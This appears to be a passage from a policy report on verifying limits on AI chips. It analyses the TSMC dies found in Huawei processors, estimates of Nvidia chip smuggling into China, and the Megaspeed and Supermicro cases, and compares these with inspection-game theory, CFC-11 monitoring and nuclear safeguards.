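The case closest to hidden production happened at TSMC, the world's best-known chipmaker. An American blacklisting in 2020 seemed to have cut Huawei off from TSMC. In October 2024, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) cited people familiar with an unpublished report, who said that TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, had found a TSMC-made processor in one of Huawei's best AI products. TSMC told the American authorities only after it learned of the finding, according to *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip* (Bicheno, 2024).

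The processor, an Ascend 910B, matched a chip that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, according to The Japan Times (2025). Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips of that design and that they had probably gone to Huawei. He dated them only to "recent years". CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports a lower figure from government officials, more than 2 million dies.

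CSIS puts the area of each die at 666 square millimetres and estimates that about 80 fit on a wafer. When Nvidia moved to the same TSMC process in 2020, about 41.5% of its dies were free of defects. At that yield, a wafer gives 33 good dies, and Huawei's 2–3 million dies would take 60,000–90,000 wafers. At a 70% yield, which seems more likely for a mature process, they would take 36,000–54,000. TSMC shipped 12.9 million twelve-inch-equivalent wafers in 2024. Even if it made all of Huawei's dies in a single year, they would have taken only 0.3–0.7% of that total.

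TSMC's possible penalty gives a rough check on this figure. The South China Morning Post reports that the penalty could exceed $1 billion and that the law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. If $1 billion is twice the value, the wafers sold for about $500 million, or $5,600 to $14,000 each. That price is plausible for a process two generations older than the one for which Epoch AI assumes $20,000 per wafer.

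Suppose TSMC had left these wafers out of a declaration and an analyst had estimated its output for that process alone. If the process accounted for a tenth of TSMC's wafers, the missing ones would have been 3–7% of the declared number. With the working error of 10% for TSMC's wafers, the alarm would have gone off 9–17% of the time, compared with 5% for an honest declaration. Yet the dies from these wafers amount to several times the target of 100,000 H100e. At the 0.38 H100e per die implied by SemiAnalysis's figures, 3 million dies equal 1.1 million H100e. Two million would equal about 570,000 if Huawei used them in pairs for the 910C and lost a quarter in packaging, as CSIS's sources reported.

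As far as anyone knows, TSMC left nothing out of its accounts, so even a perfect estimate of its output would have matched them. It made the wafers for a paying customer but apparently didn't know who would end up with the dies. A production declaration would help with a case like this only if it listed the buyer of each batch and someone checked where the chips went next.

Huawei had far more dies than Chinese factories had made for it, and estimates of its supply could in principle have shown this gap. But before the teardown, press reports said SMIC had made the 910B, even in a Tom's Hardware article about photographs of the die. After the teardown, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* said that old stock could hardly explain sales of more than half a million processors in 2024.

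SMIC's production could have accounted for those sales, however. CSIS estimates that SMIC was processing 20,000 wafers a month on its 7-nanometre lines and getting about 16 fully working dies from each. At that rate, half a million dies would have taken 31,000 wafers, or 13% of a year's output. Making 2–3 million would have taken all of SMIC's 7-nanometre output for six to nine months. That is harder to overlook, but Huawei was stockpiling some dies rather than selling them all in chips. No estimate published before the teardown appears to have identified the TSMC supply.

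A teardown needs only one chip, works just as well however large the industry becomes, and can be repeated. Notebookcheck reported that specialists who later opened a 910C found TSMC dies and older memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC pointed out that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in 2024, not a more recent product. But a teardown can't show how many chips exist, and the counts of Huawei's dies came from officials and researchers. A teardown also requires getting hold of a chip, which would be much harder if a government kept all its hidden chips in its own data centres.

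### Estimating how many chips smugglers moved

Smuggling doesn't change the count of chips produced, but it provides many more cases of hidden chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, a practice American rules generally allow.

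Smugglers have to get chips out of the lawful supply chain and then sell them in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends. For the export side, it used indictments and news reports to list alleged cases from 2024 and 2025. These add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, account for 89% of that computing power.

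Epoch AI reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. The *detection rate* is the share of smuggled computing power that investigators and journalists have discovered. Epoch AI assumed a median of about 25% and a range of 10–80%, although a footnote gives the top of the range as 60%.

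A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed detection rate. Counting three-quarters of the alleged Supermicro chips, half of Megaspeed's and all the rest, then subtracting 20% of that total for inaccurate reporting, leaves about 150,000 H100e. Dividing by a detection rate of 25% gives about 610,000, while a rate of 10% gives 1.5 million and a rate of 80% gives 190,000. Epoch AI's full simulation of the export side has a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so varying the detection rate alone could produce nearly the whole range.

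The 25% is an estimate influenced by detection rates for other offences, not a measurement of chip smuggling. Epoch AI gives those rates as 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It argues that smuggled chips are easier to discover than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but it means a chip counts as detected even if investigators learn about it a year after it reached China. The chance of discovering a smuggled chip in time to act must be lower.

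Epoch AI also made an estimate from the Chinese end, multiplying the number of chip dealers in China by the number of chips each one sold. Selling restricted chips is legal there, so dealers advertise and journalists can find them. Epoch AI assumed 38–150 dealers in 2024 and 20–200 in 2025, each usually selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. At the geometric midpoints of the 2024 ranges, about 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 chips in total. A few very large dealers could push the total much higher. Epoch AI then added chips that buyers import without a dealer. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 combined, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

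Averaging the two methods gives a narrower interval than either method alone. The narrower interval would be well justified if the methods' errors were independent, but both methods use some of the same news reports. Epoch AI also cannot tell how many of the chips the Financial Times found on sale in 2025 came from the alleged Supermicro scheme. Even the narrower interval implies a standard deviation of about 52% on a logarithmic scale, larger than the working value of 40% for Huawei's output.

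Two other groups have made comparable estimates. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It modelled shell companies that buy small lots from resellers, and front companies that set up as cloud providers and order directly from server makers. CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considered these data patchy and probably unreliable. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS work to 2025.

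The table uses Epoch AI's summary of all three estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets. The yearly medians do not add up exactly because the distributions are skewed.

| Period and unit | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Both years, chips | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) |
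| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, H100e | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years, H100e | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's combined estimate is 23% higher in number of chips but 47% higher in computing power, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved more of the newer models. The similar chip counts are weak evidence that either estimate is right, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI based much of its dealer calculation on the CNAS model.

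### Megaspeed's missing processors

Megaspeed is a Singaporean company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Its case is a one-company version of the industry-wide balances calculated earlier. According to Thairath Online, Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs data to find that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That left 50,000 unaccounted for, which Epoch AI converts to about 111,000 H100e because most seem to be Blackwells.

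The gap is close to the 100,000 H100e target. No estimate of world output could reveal a gap of that size, but it is obvious here because Megaspeed is so much smaller than the industry. The imports were 1.58 times the inventory, which is enough to reach the detection threshold even with a σ of 14%. When customs records identify the product, the analyst also doesn't need to divide revenue by a guessed price. But only the import figure came from public data. Nvidia compiled the inventory by visiting data centres, which an outsider could not have done.

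Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, cites Bloomberg's finding that at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors arrived in November 2025. If the import total includes them and Nvidia took its inventory before they arrived, the true gap was about 32,000. Nvidia told Bloomberg in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but did not say how many processors it found. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware.

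Nvidia's own sales records did not settle the matter either. Bloomberg found that the company's count of processors sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners, which it had given to American officials, was 50,000 too low. These may or may not be the 50,000 missing from the inventory. The November imports also came five months after Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed. Nvidia's chief executive told senators that the company cut off Megaspeed for resisting inspections, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026).

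Officials suspected Megaspeed long before the public did. The US Commerce Department began examining the company in 2024, after its own monitoring raised concerns, according to *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (EconoTimes, 2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for a broad set of sales records, according to *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (EconoTimes, 2026). The New York Times published an investigation that October, according to Tom's Hardware. More than a year later, in November 2026, the government confirmed a criminal investigation, and Commerce put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its trade blacklist. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that may explain part of the delay.

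### The Supermicro indictment

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips to China. One was Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro. He and another defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded not guilty, but Sun signed a plea agreement in September (Farrell 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*).

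On December 8, the government announced a new indictment that added a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao. It alleges that the defendants diverted servers for Megaspeed and others (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). This appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026). The charges do not accuse Nvidia of direct involvement, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

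Much of the evidence Farrell describes is private text messages, which no analyst could have bought. Another piece resembles the Megaspeed balance. Epoch AI quotes the March indictment as alleging that the first buyer, "Company-1", could not have stored or used all the servers it was ordering. Someone who knew the orders and the size of the buyer's data centres could have noticed the mismatch without reading any messages.

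The new indictment also suggests that Epoch AI's estimate may count some chips twice. In April, Epoch AI thought that Megaspeed and Company-1 were different companies and listed the two cases separately, at 111,000 and 141,000 H100e. Prosecutors now allege that Liaw told a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and send them to Megaspeed. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were already in the Supermicro total, the simplified export-side estimate would fall from 610,000 to 430,000 H100e. The real overlap could be much smaller, since a thousand servers with eight processors each would hold only 8,000 processors.

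### What gave the chips away

This table includes the largest known cases and two smaller ones. The sizes for Supermicro, Megaspeed and Singapore are allegations or unexplained gaps, not proven diversions.

| Case | What exposed it | Size | Delay before the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies for Huawei | A teardown, leaked to journalists | 2–3 million dies; about 570,000–1.1 million H100e | Unknown, but long enough to make more than 2 million dies |
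| Supermicro | Prosecutors | $2.5 billion of servers; about 141,000 H100e | About ten months from the alleged April–May 2025 shipments to the first charges |
| Megaspeed | Government monitoring, then journalists, customs data and Nvidia's site visits | 50,000 processors; about 111,000 H100e | 10–21 months after officials began looking |
| Chips on sale in China, April–July 2025 | Financial Times journalists | More than $1 billion; about 44,000 H100e | Three months or less |
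| Singapore server fraud | Singapore's authorities | $390 million of servers | Unknown |
| An order placed by a broker called "William" | Journalists who interviewed him | 2,400 H100s | Unknown |
| Hao Global | Prosecutors | 1,776 H100s | Unknown |

No case in the table came to light because an estimate of total output disagreed with a reported figure. Public data contributed more narrowly, when someone was looking at a particular product, company or market. Customs records provided the import figures for the Megaspeed balance, dealers' advertisements led journalists to smuggled chips, and TechInsights examined a Huawei product it had obtained.

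Even a site visit can fail to expose smuggling. The broker's order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the equipment was properly installed, yet Epoch AI still counts the 2,400 chips as smuggled. Investigators can also easily lose track of chips after a sale. Fortune (2025) reported that in the Singapore case, the authorities knew that servers had gone to Malaysia but not whether they had stayed there.

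Insiders helped in several of these cases by talking to journalists, but nobody has publicly credited a whistleblower with exposing any of the three cases above 100,000 H100e. CNAS recommends paying people who report export violations, citing a similar American programme for securities fraud that has helped the government collect at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011.

The journalists who found chips on sale in 2025 exposed them the fastest, but could not trace most of them to a particular supplier. Investigators have identified suppliers and buyers in more detail, but took many months. During a ten-month delay, a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete about ten training runs of 10^26 operations each.

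### The cases nobody found

Detection has probably been worse than the table shows, because the table includes only discovered cases. The evidence from Huawei's factories has the same problem. The delays in the table are also too short on average, because schemes that are still hidden have no discovery date. American prosecutors and journalists have mostly looked for Nvidia chips going to China, so the table provides little evidence about other chips or other countries.

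Two independent searches would give a better estimate of how many smuggling schemes remain undiscovered. Suppose one search finds ten schemes, another finds eight, and four are on both lists. The first search found half of the schemes on the second list, so it probably found about half of all schemes, which would make the total about 20. The two searches found 14 between them, leaving about six that neither found. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

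The chip cases don't yet allow such a calculation. Epoch AI's lists of export cases and dealer cases share five named cases, but only because the same reporting covered both ends of the trade, so the overlap can't be used to estimate how many schemes both searches missed. Separate investigations that recorded serial numbers could provide a real test, because they could identify the same chip wherever it turned up.

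## Whether public data would deter cheating

Public data could deter a government from hiding AI chips even if exposure is not nearly certain, as long as the risk outweighs the likely gain. Most train passengers buy a ticket even when they don't expect an inspector, because the fine is many times the fare, and a government may reason in the same way.

### When cheating pays

Game theorists call this problem an *inspection game*. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats and nobody finds out, loses L if someone does, and gains nothing by being honest. If the chance of exposure is p, cheating brings an average of (1 − p)G − pL. Cheating pays when this is more than zero, which means when:

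p < G / (G + L)

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives an equivalent condition for arms control treaties in general. Deterring a state requires a 50% chance of exposure if it would lose as much as it hoped to gain, and a 20% chance if it would lose four times as much.

A diversion too small to detect reliably can therefore still be too risky to attempt. The table shows how many hidden chips, in addition to one million declared chips, would make an alarm likely enough to deter the state. It uses the working error sizes and a 5% false alarm rate, and assumes for now that an alarm always exposes a state that is cheating.

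| Producer | σ | Deterred if L is four times G (20% chance) | Deterred if L equals G (50% chance) | 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, with detailed accounts (Nvidia) | 15% | 130,000 | 280,000 | 640,000 |
| Open, without separate accounts (Amazon, Google) | 35% | 320,000 | 780,000 | 2.2 million |
| Opaque (Huawei) | 40% | 380,000 | 930,000 | 2.7 million |

With a σ of 15%, 100,000 hidden chips would set off the alarm 16% of the time, which deters a state only if it would lose more than five times as much by being caught as it could gain by cheating. Analysts could raise the chance of an alarm by tolerating more false alarms, to 20% with a false alarm rate of 7% and to 50% with a rate of 26%. If the declared output were 10 million chips, however, the original test would detect the same 100,000 hidden chips only 5.7% of the time, barely more often than it would flag an honest state.

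Nobody can measure G or L. A government would put G very high if it thought the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the others. It might also put L low, because a country with such a lead may not fear punishment.

### Proof, punishment and delay

An alarm may not lead to proof. If investigators could confirm only half of the alarms that cheating set off, a state with L at four times G would need to face a 40% chance of an alarm to be deterred, and the table's figure of 130,000 chips would rise to 230,000. The chance of exposure could never exceed 50%, so if L equalled G, even a very large diversion might be worth the risk.

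Weak punishment has a similar effect. If other states would act on only a quarter of proven violations, an L of four times G effectively equals G, and the chance of exposure needed to deter cheating rises from 20% to 50%. This worry is realistic because, as Baker notes, the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no penalties for breaking it. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, and governments then decide what to do.

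Harsher penalties might not make up for a low chance of detection. Spengler, of the University of York, contrasts two views of this. In Gary Becker's economic model of crime, a very high penalty can make up for very little detection. George Tsebelis argued that this fails when inspectors respond to offenders, because inspectors who expect less crime will inspect less. This is less of a problem for public data, because investors want estimates of chip output whether or not anyone is cheating. But the inspectors needed to follow up an alarm could still become lax.

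False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they harm honest states. If an honest state loses F from each false alarm, and the false alarm rate is α, the chance of exposure needed to deter cheating rises to (G + αF) / (G + L). If L is four times G and the false alarm rate is 5%, an F of half of G raises the requirement only from 20% to 20.5%. If other states punished every alarm as though it were a violation, F would equal L and the requirement would be 24%. Investigating before punishing therefore strengthens deterrence and is also fairer.

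Avenhaus found that false alarms also keep inspections from deterring all cheating. An inspector who is sure that a state is honest has no reason to check, because any alarm would be false. But if the inspector stops checking, the state has a reason to cheat, so in the model it cheats occasionally. With a test that has a 5% false alarm rate and a 95% chance of detection, the state cheats about 0.5% of the time if the inspector values catching a violation ten times as much as avoiding a false alarm.

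The inspector can avoid this by publicly committing to run the test at a stated false alarm rate. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) calls this "inspector leadership" and notes that it improves the inspector's result. For chips, analysts could announce the alarm rule years ahead but keep each estimate sealed until the declaration arrives.

Delay is more damaging, because the cheating state can use the chips until someone finds them. If it keeps 80% of its gain even when exposed, the chance of exposure needed to deter it rises from 50% to 83% when L equals G, but only from 20% to 24% when L is four times G. This means only a severe punishment can still deter a state after a long delay.

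Avenhaus describes a model, developed with the physicist Morton Canty, in which a cheat's gain grows steadily through the year and a thorough inspection at the end always finds the violation. With no earlier check, the punishment has to exceed a full year's gain to deter cheating. One perfect check halfway through the year cuts that to half a year's gain. If the cheat can't tell when the check will come, 37% of a year's gain is enough. If the date is known and the check finds the violation only 16% of the time, like the test for 100,000 hidden chips, the punishment needed is still about 87% of a year's gain.

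Some violations do their damage too quickly for public data to help. *Timely inspection and deterrence* introduces a "critical time", the longest a violation can go undetected before the agreement fails its purpose. If the purpose is to stop anyone from training a model with 10^26 operations, the critical time for 100,000 H100s is about a month. Quarterly accounts would usually arrive too late to stop the training run, though the threat of later punishment might still prevent it.

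### What a cheat has to worry about

The calculations so far assume that a cheating government knows the chance of exposure. It can read every published estimate, but it can't foresee what people will look for next. TechInsights needed only one Huawei product to find TSMC's dies. A careful government might plan for a much higher chance of exposure than 16%, because it can't rule out a similar discovery.

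But uncertainty can also encourage cheating. A government that has read the estimates knows they are often wrong by more than the amount it wants to hide. It can prepare an explanation, such as poor yield, for the gap between estimated and declared output. The risk of exposure by unknown sources seems more likely to deter a cautious government than one that already believes it is in a race.

Evidence also accumulates over time. A hidden programme with an independent 10% chance of exposure each year would have a 41% chance of being exposed within five years and 65% within ten. Archived satellite images and old customs records would let investigators check earlier years when a clue emerged later. The yearly chances are not really independent, though, because an analyst who repeats the same pricing mistake every year will keep missing the same chips. And if exposure took five years, the chips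 would be old by then and the models trained on them would already exist.

The number of accomplices may matter more. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 0.1% chance per year of revealing it. The yearly chance of a leak is then about 5% with 50 people and 63% with 1,000. These figures are invented, but they show why a secret factory is riskier than a false entry in a known factory's books. Most workers at a declared factory wouldn't know which wafers its owner had declared.

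Scher and colleagues point out that even a data centre needs researchers, operators, hardware vendors and cooling technicians. They expect whistleblowers to come forward because states would probably sign a strict agreement only when many people feared AI. That is plausible in an open society, but a government could choose loyal staff and threaten their families. Nobody has publicly credited a whistleblower with exposing any of the largest smuggling schemes.

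Governments can show public evidence to everyone without exposing a spy or revealing what a secret satellite can do. This matters because foreign governments may distrust an accusation they can't check. Baker suggests that IAEA investigations are useful even when intelligence agencies already know about a site, because the agencies' secret methods and national loyalties make their findings less credible abroad. Customs records or a commercial satellite image could similarly make an accusation about chip production more credible. A statistical gap in estimated output would persuade far fewer people, since the accused state could offer several innocent explanations that nobody could quickly disprove.

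### A banned gas in the open air

Public measurements have exposed hidden production before. CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used mainly in insulating foam, refrigeration and aerosols. It destroys the ozone layer, so the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to end production worldwide by 2010. Countries reported production close to zero from 2006 onward.

CFC-11 lasts for decades in the atmosphere, and scientists have measured it at remote sites since the 1970s. Its concentration should have fallen faster as old foam ran out of gas to leak. But *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. It estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, with a standard error of 5,000 tonnes. The formula used for chips would put the alarm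 level at about 8,200 tonnes and the threshold for 95% detection at about 16,500. The estimated rise was above the alarm level but below the 95% threshold, so the scientists were a little lucky to see it so clearly.

More than one measurement pointed to new emissions of CFC-11. The difference in its concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, which suggested the source was in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with industrial gases from eastern Asia, which it had not done before 2012.

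Montzka and colleagues then considered innocent explanations. Changes in atmospheric circulation could account for up to half of the estimated increase, but simulations with constant emissions didn't reproduce the change in the difference between the hemispheres. Demolished buildings release gas from old foam, but probably too slowly to explain the increase. Factories can make CFC-11 by accident while producing other chemicals, but they should make little and capture most of it. That left new, unreported production as the most likely explanation.

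Finding the producers took more work. A follow-up study traced at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces, according to *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* by NOAA, the American government's ocean and atmosphere agency. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, asked foam companies directly. Its *Unexpected CFC-11 emissions* reports that more than 85% of the Chinese companies surveyed confirmed using the gas.

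Global CFC-11 emissions fell soon after China tightened its enforcement. In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) found that they fell by 18,000 tonnes in one year, with a standard error of 6,000 tonnes, to about their 2008–2012 level. They thought enforcement in China and elsewhere had probably caused the drop, which came before the pandemic slowed the economy.

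The case supports the view that open evidence can end a violation, but it gives little reason to think that such evidence deters one. The producers went ahead even though the measuring stations were publicly known. They appear to have been companies breaking Chinese law, and each may have thought that nobody could trace the gas back to it. A government that signed an agreement on chips would find it harder to avoid blame.

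Exposure was also slow. The emissions rose after 2012, and scientists announced the rise in 2018. The UN Environment Programme's page *CFC-11* says that experts now think the hidden production started around 2007, about eleven years before the announcement. They estimate that it totalled 320,000–700,000 tonnes by 2019. Lawful production peaked at about 400,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s.

The size of the violation is still in dispute. Most of the gas stays in the foam at first, so emissions are only a proxy for production. Montzka and colleagues calculated in 2021 that hidden production had averaged between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise*, argue that ageing foam could explain part of the increase and that earlier studies overestimated the hidden production. They report that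 Chinese enforcement in 2018 seized only 29.9 tonnes of illegal CFC-11, less than 0.1% of the UN experts' lowest estimate for that year. The inspectors may have missed most of the producers, or hidden production may have been much lower than the experts estimated.

Chips would be harder to monitor this way because they leave no trace in the atmosphere, while CFC-11 eventually leaks into air that anyone can sample. Lawful production of CFC-11 was also supposed to be zero, so a rise in emissions had far fewer innocent explanations than a gap in the accounts of a fast-growing industry would. Even with these advantages, the scientists took more than five years to expose the new emissions.

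### The nuclear sites nobody declared

Nuclear safeguards are a test of what happens when one route to cheating becomes risky. The IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material from declared sites. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert enough material for a bomb from a site covered by the standard agreement, although dozens of states have had nuclear facilities over about 50 years.

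States that wanted nuclear weapons instead built secret sites. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all did so while under the standard agreement, and the IAEA's routine checks, which were designed for declared sites, missed them. Baker cites experts who say the negotiators had assumed that national intelligence agencies would find and report any secret sites.

The inspections probably explain part of the clean record at declared sites. But few states have tried to build a bomb, and those that did may have preferred secret sites for other reasons. The record still suggests that a strong check on declared chip factories might push a determined state towards an undeclared line. Estimates of declared output would not help find that line, so an agreement would need a count of machines from the start.

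In the 1990s, the Iraqi case prompted governments to agree on the Additional Protocol, a voluntary extension that lets inspectors visit many more places at 24 hours' notice. Baker calls it nearly untested against secret weapons programmes. The inspectors still depend heavily on tips from intelligence agencies, and they can be slow to reach a conclusion. For 2021, they were still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with the protocol had undeclared material or activities.

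Detection didn't always bring an effective response, either. The first inspections in North Korea showed that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. Years of diplomacy followed, but it still built a bomb. An analyst could likewise correctly identify hidden chips without prompting an effective response.

### What would lower the threshold

Better disclosure would help more than better analysis of the existing data. The simplest improvement would be for chip designers to publish how many chips of each type they make. Cambricon already publishes its total. Even with counts by type, the smallest diversion the 2025 memory balance could reliably detect would fall only from about 3 million B300s to 2 million, because the analyst would still have to guess the price of memory and the size of the market.

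Memory makers could remove both guesses by publishing HBM shipments by customer, in gigabytes. At $15 per gigabyte, the 2025 market was about 2.3 billion gigabytes. If the remaining error were 1% of that, the threshold would be 77 million gigabytes, enough for about 270,000 B300s. An error of 0.1% would lower the threshold to 27,000 B300s, or about 64,000 H100e. That accuracy seems achievable only if the companies count every stack and the buyers confirm the deliveries. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would presumably object to publishing their customers' orders, but they could give the figures to an international body in confidence.

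A register of chipmaking machines would help most in monitoring countries without EUV machines. In the earlier example of a country with 300 immersion machines, an analyst working from public data could miss dozens of them, enough to make millions of H100e a year. If toolmakers reported every delivery by serial number and owners had to account for each machine, a single missing one would stand out. The register would not cover machines from a domestic toolmaker that joined in the cheating.

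Inspections could find things that no published figure would reveal. In the earlier example, a factory hides 53,000 B300s by declaring a packaging failure rate of 11% instead of the true 10%, so about 9% of its declared scrap does not exist. If the factory had to keep its failed packages, inspectors who asked to see 30 of the declared failures at random would have a 94% chance of picking at least one that was missing.

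| Measure | Threshold without it | Threshold with it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published chip counts by type | 3 million B300s | 2 million B300s | Designers and memory makers report honestly |
| HBM shipments by customer, 1% error | 2 million B300s | 270,000 B300s | Memory makers report honestly and chip counts are known |
| HBM shipments by customer, 0.1% error | 2 million B300s | 27,000 B300s | Suppliers and buyers count every stack |
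| Register of immersion machines | 49 machines; about 5 million H100e a year | 1 machine; 65,000–140,000 H100e a year | Toolmakers report every delivery |
| Random checks of scrap | Far above 53,000 B300s | 53,000 B300s, with a 94% chance of detection | Inspectors have access and factories keep failed packages |

The first four rows depend on suppliers reporting honestly, which is their weak point. That assumption is reasonable when the suppliers are outside the cheating country. But a state with its own chip designers, memory makers and toolmakers could falsify all their reports together, and only physical access would reveal the falsification.

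### Adding other kinds of check

The main proposals for verifying AI agreements don't rely on public data alone. Scher and Thiergart would add inspections and cameras to make sure counted chips stay where their owners say they are. They think whistleblower programmes and interviews could also be used to check claims about chip production. Many of the technical tools they discuss need years of development, but they argue that inspectors with enough access can often work without them.

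*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives outside observation a clearer role. It combines observation without the other state's cooperation with three other checks: security features inside chips, monitoring devices elsewhere in the data centre, and information from staff. Satellite images and intelligence can make it harder for a state to leave whole sites out of its declaration. The other checks can then examine in detail what happens at the declared sites.

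Researchers disagree somewhat about how far to trust information from people. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three of their six layers, and say that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. Harack and colleagues like how quickly states could set up programmes that rely on staff for information, but consider staff too unreliable for an agreement to depend on them alone. The second view seems safer for chip production, where a small, carefully chosen group might be able to keep a diversion secret.

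Features inside chips can't solve the production problem either. Baker and colleagues discuss chips that block forbidden work even in a hidden data centre. But they note that monitors would first have to find the factories, and a state making its own secret chips could leave the feature out.

Several weak checks can together create a serious risk of detection. Suppose public data have a 16% chance of exposing a diversion, and inspections and whistleblowers each have a 20% chance. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 46%, compared with 36% without public data. A 46% chance would easily deter a state whose L is four times G and would come close to deterring one whose L equals G.

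Public data could contribute more by helping inspectors choose where to look. If a country has 50 declared factory buildings and inspectors can search ten a year, a random choice gives them a 20% chance of searching the one with an undeclared line. If customs records, satellite images and company accounts correctly narrow the search to 20 buildings, the chance rises to 50%. The inspectors would still need to visit some of the other 30 at random, or the cheat would learn to put the line in a building that looks ordinary from outside.

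Baker and colleagues suggest raising the pressure in steps when the evidence is ambiguous. The other states could ask for clarification, then investigate a particular site, demand more intrusive checks, ask for a temporary shutdown of some computing clusters, and finally impose partial penalties. An alarm from public data would justify the first step and perhaps the second. If the accused state then refused to let inspectors in, that would be better evidence against it than the original gap.
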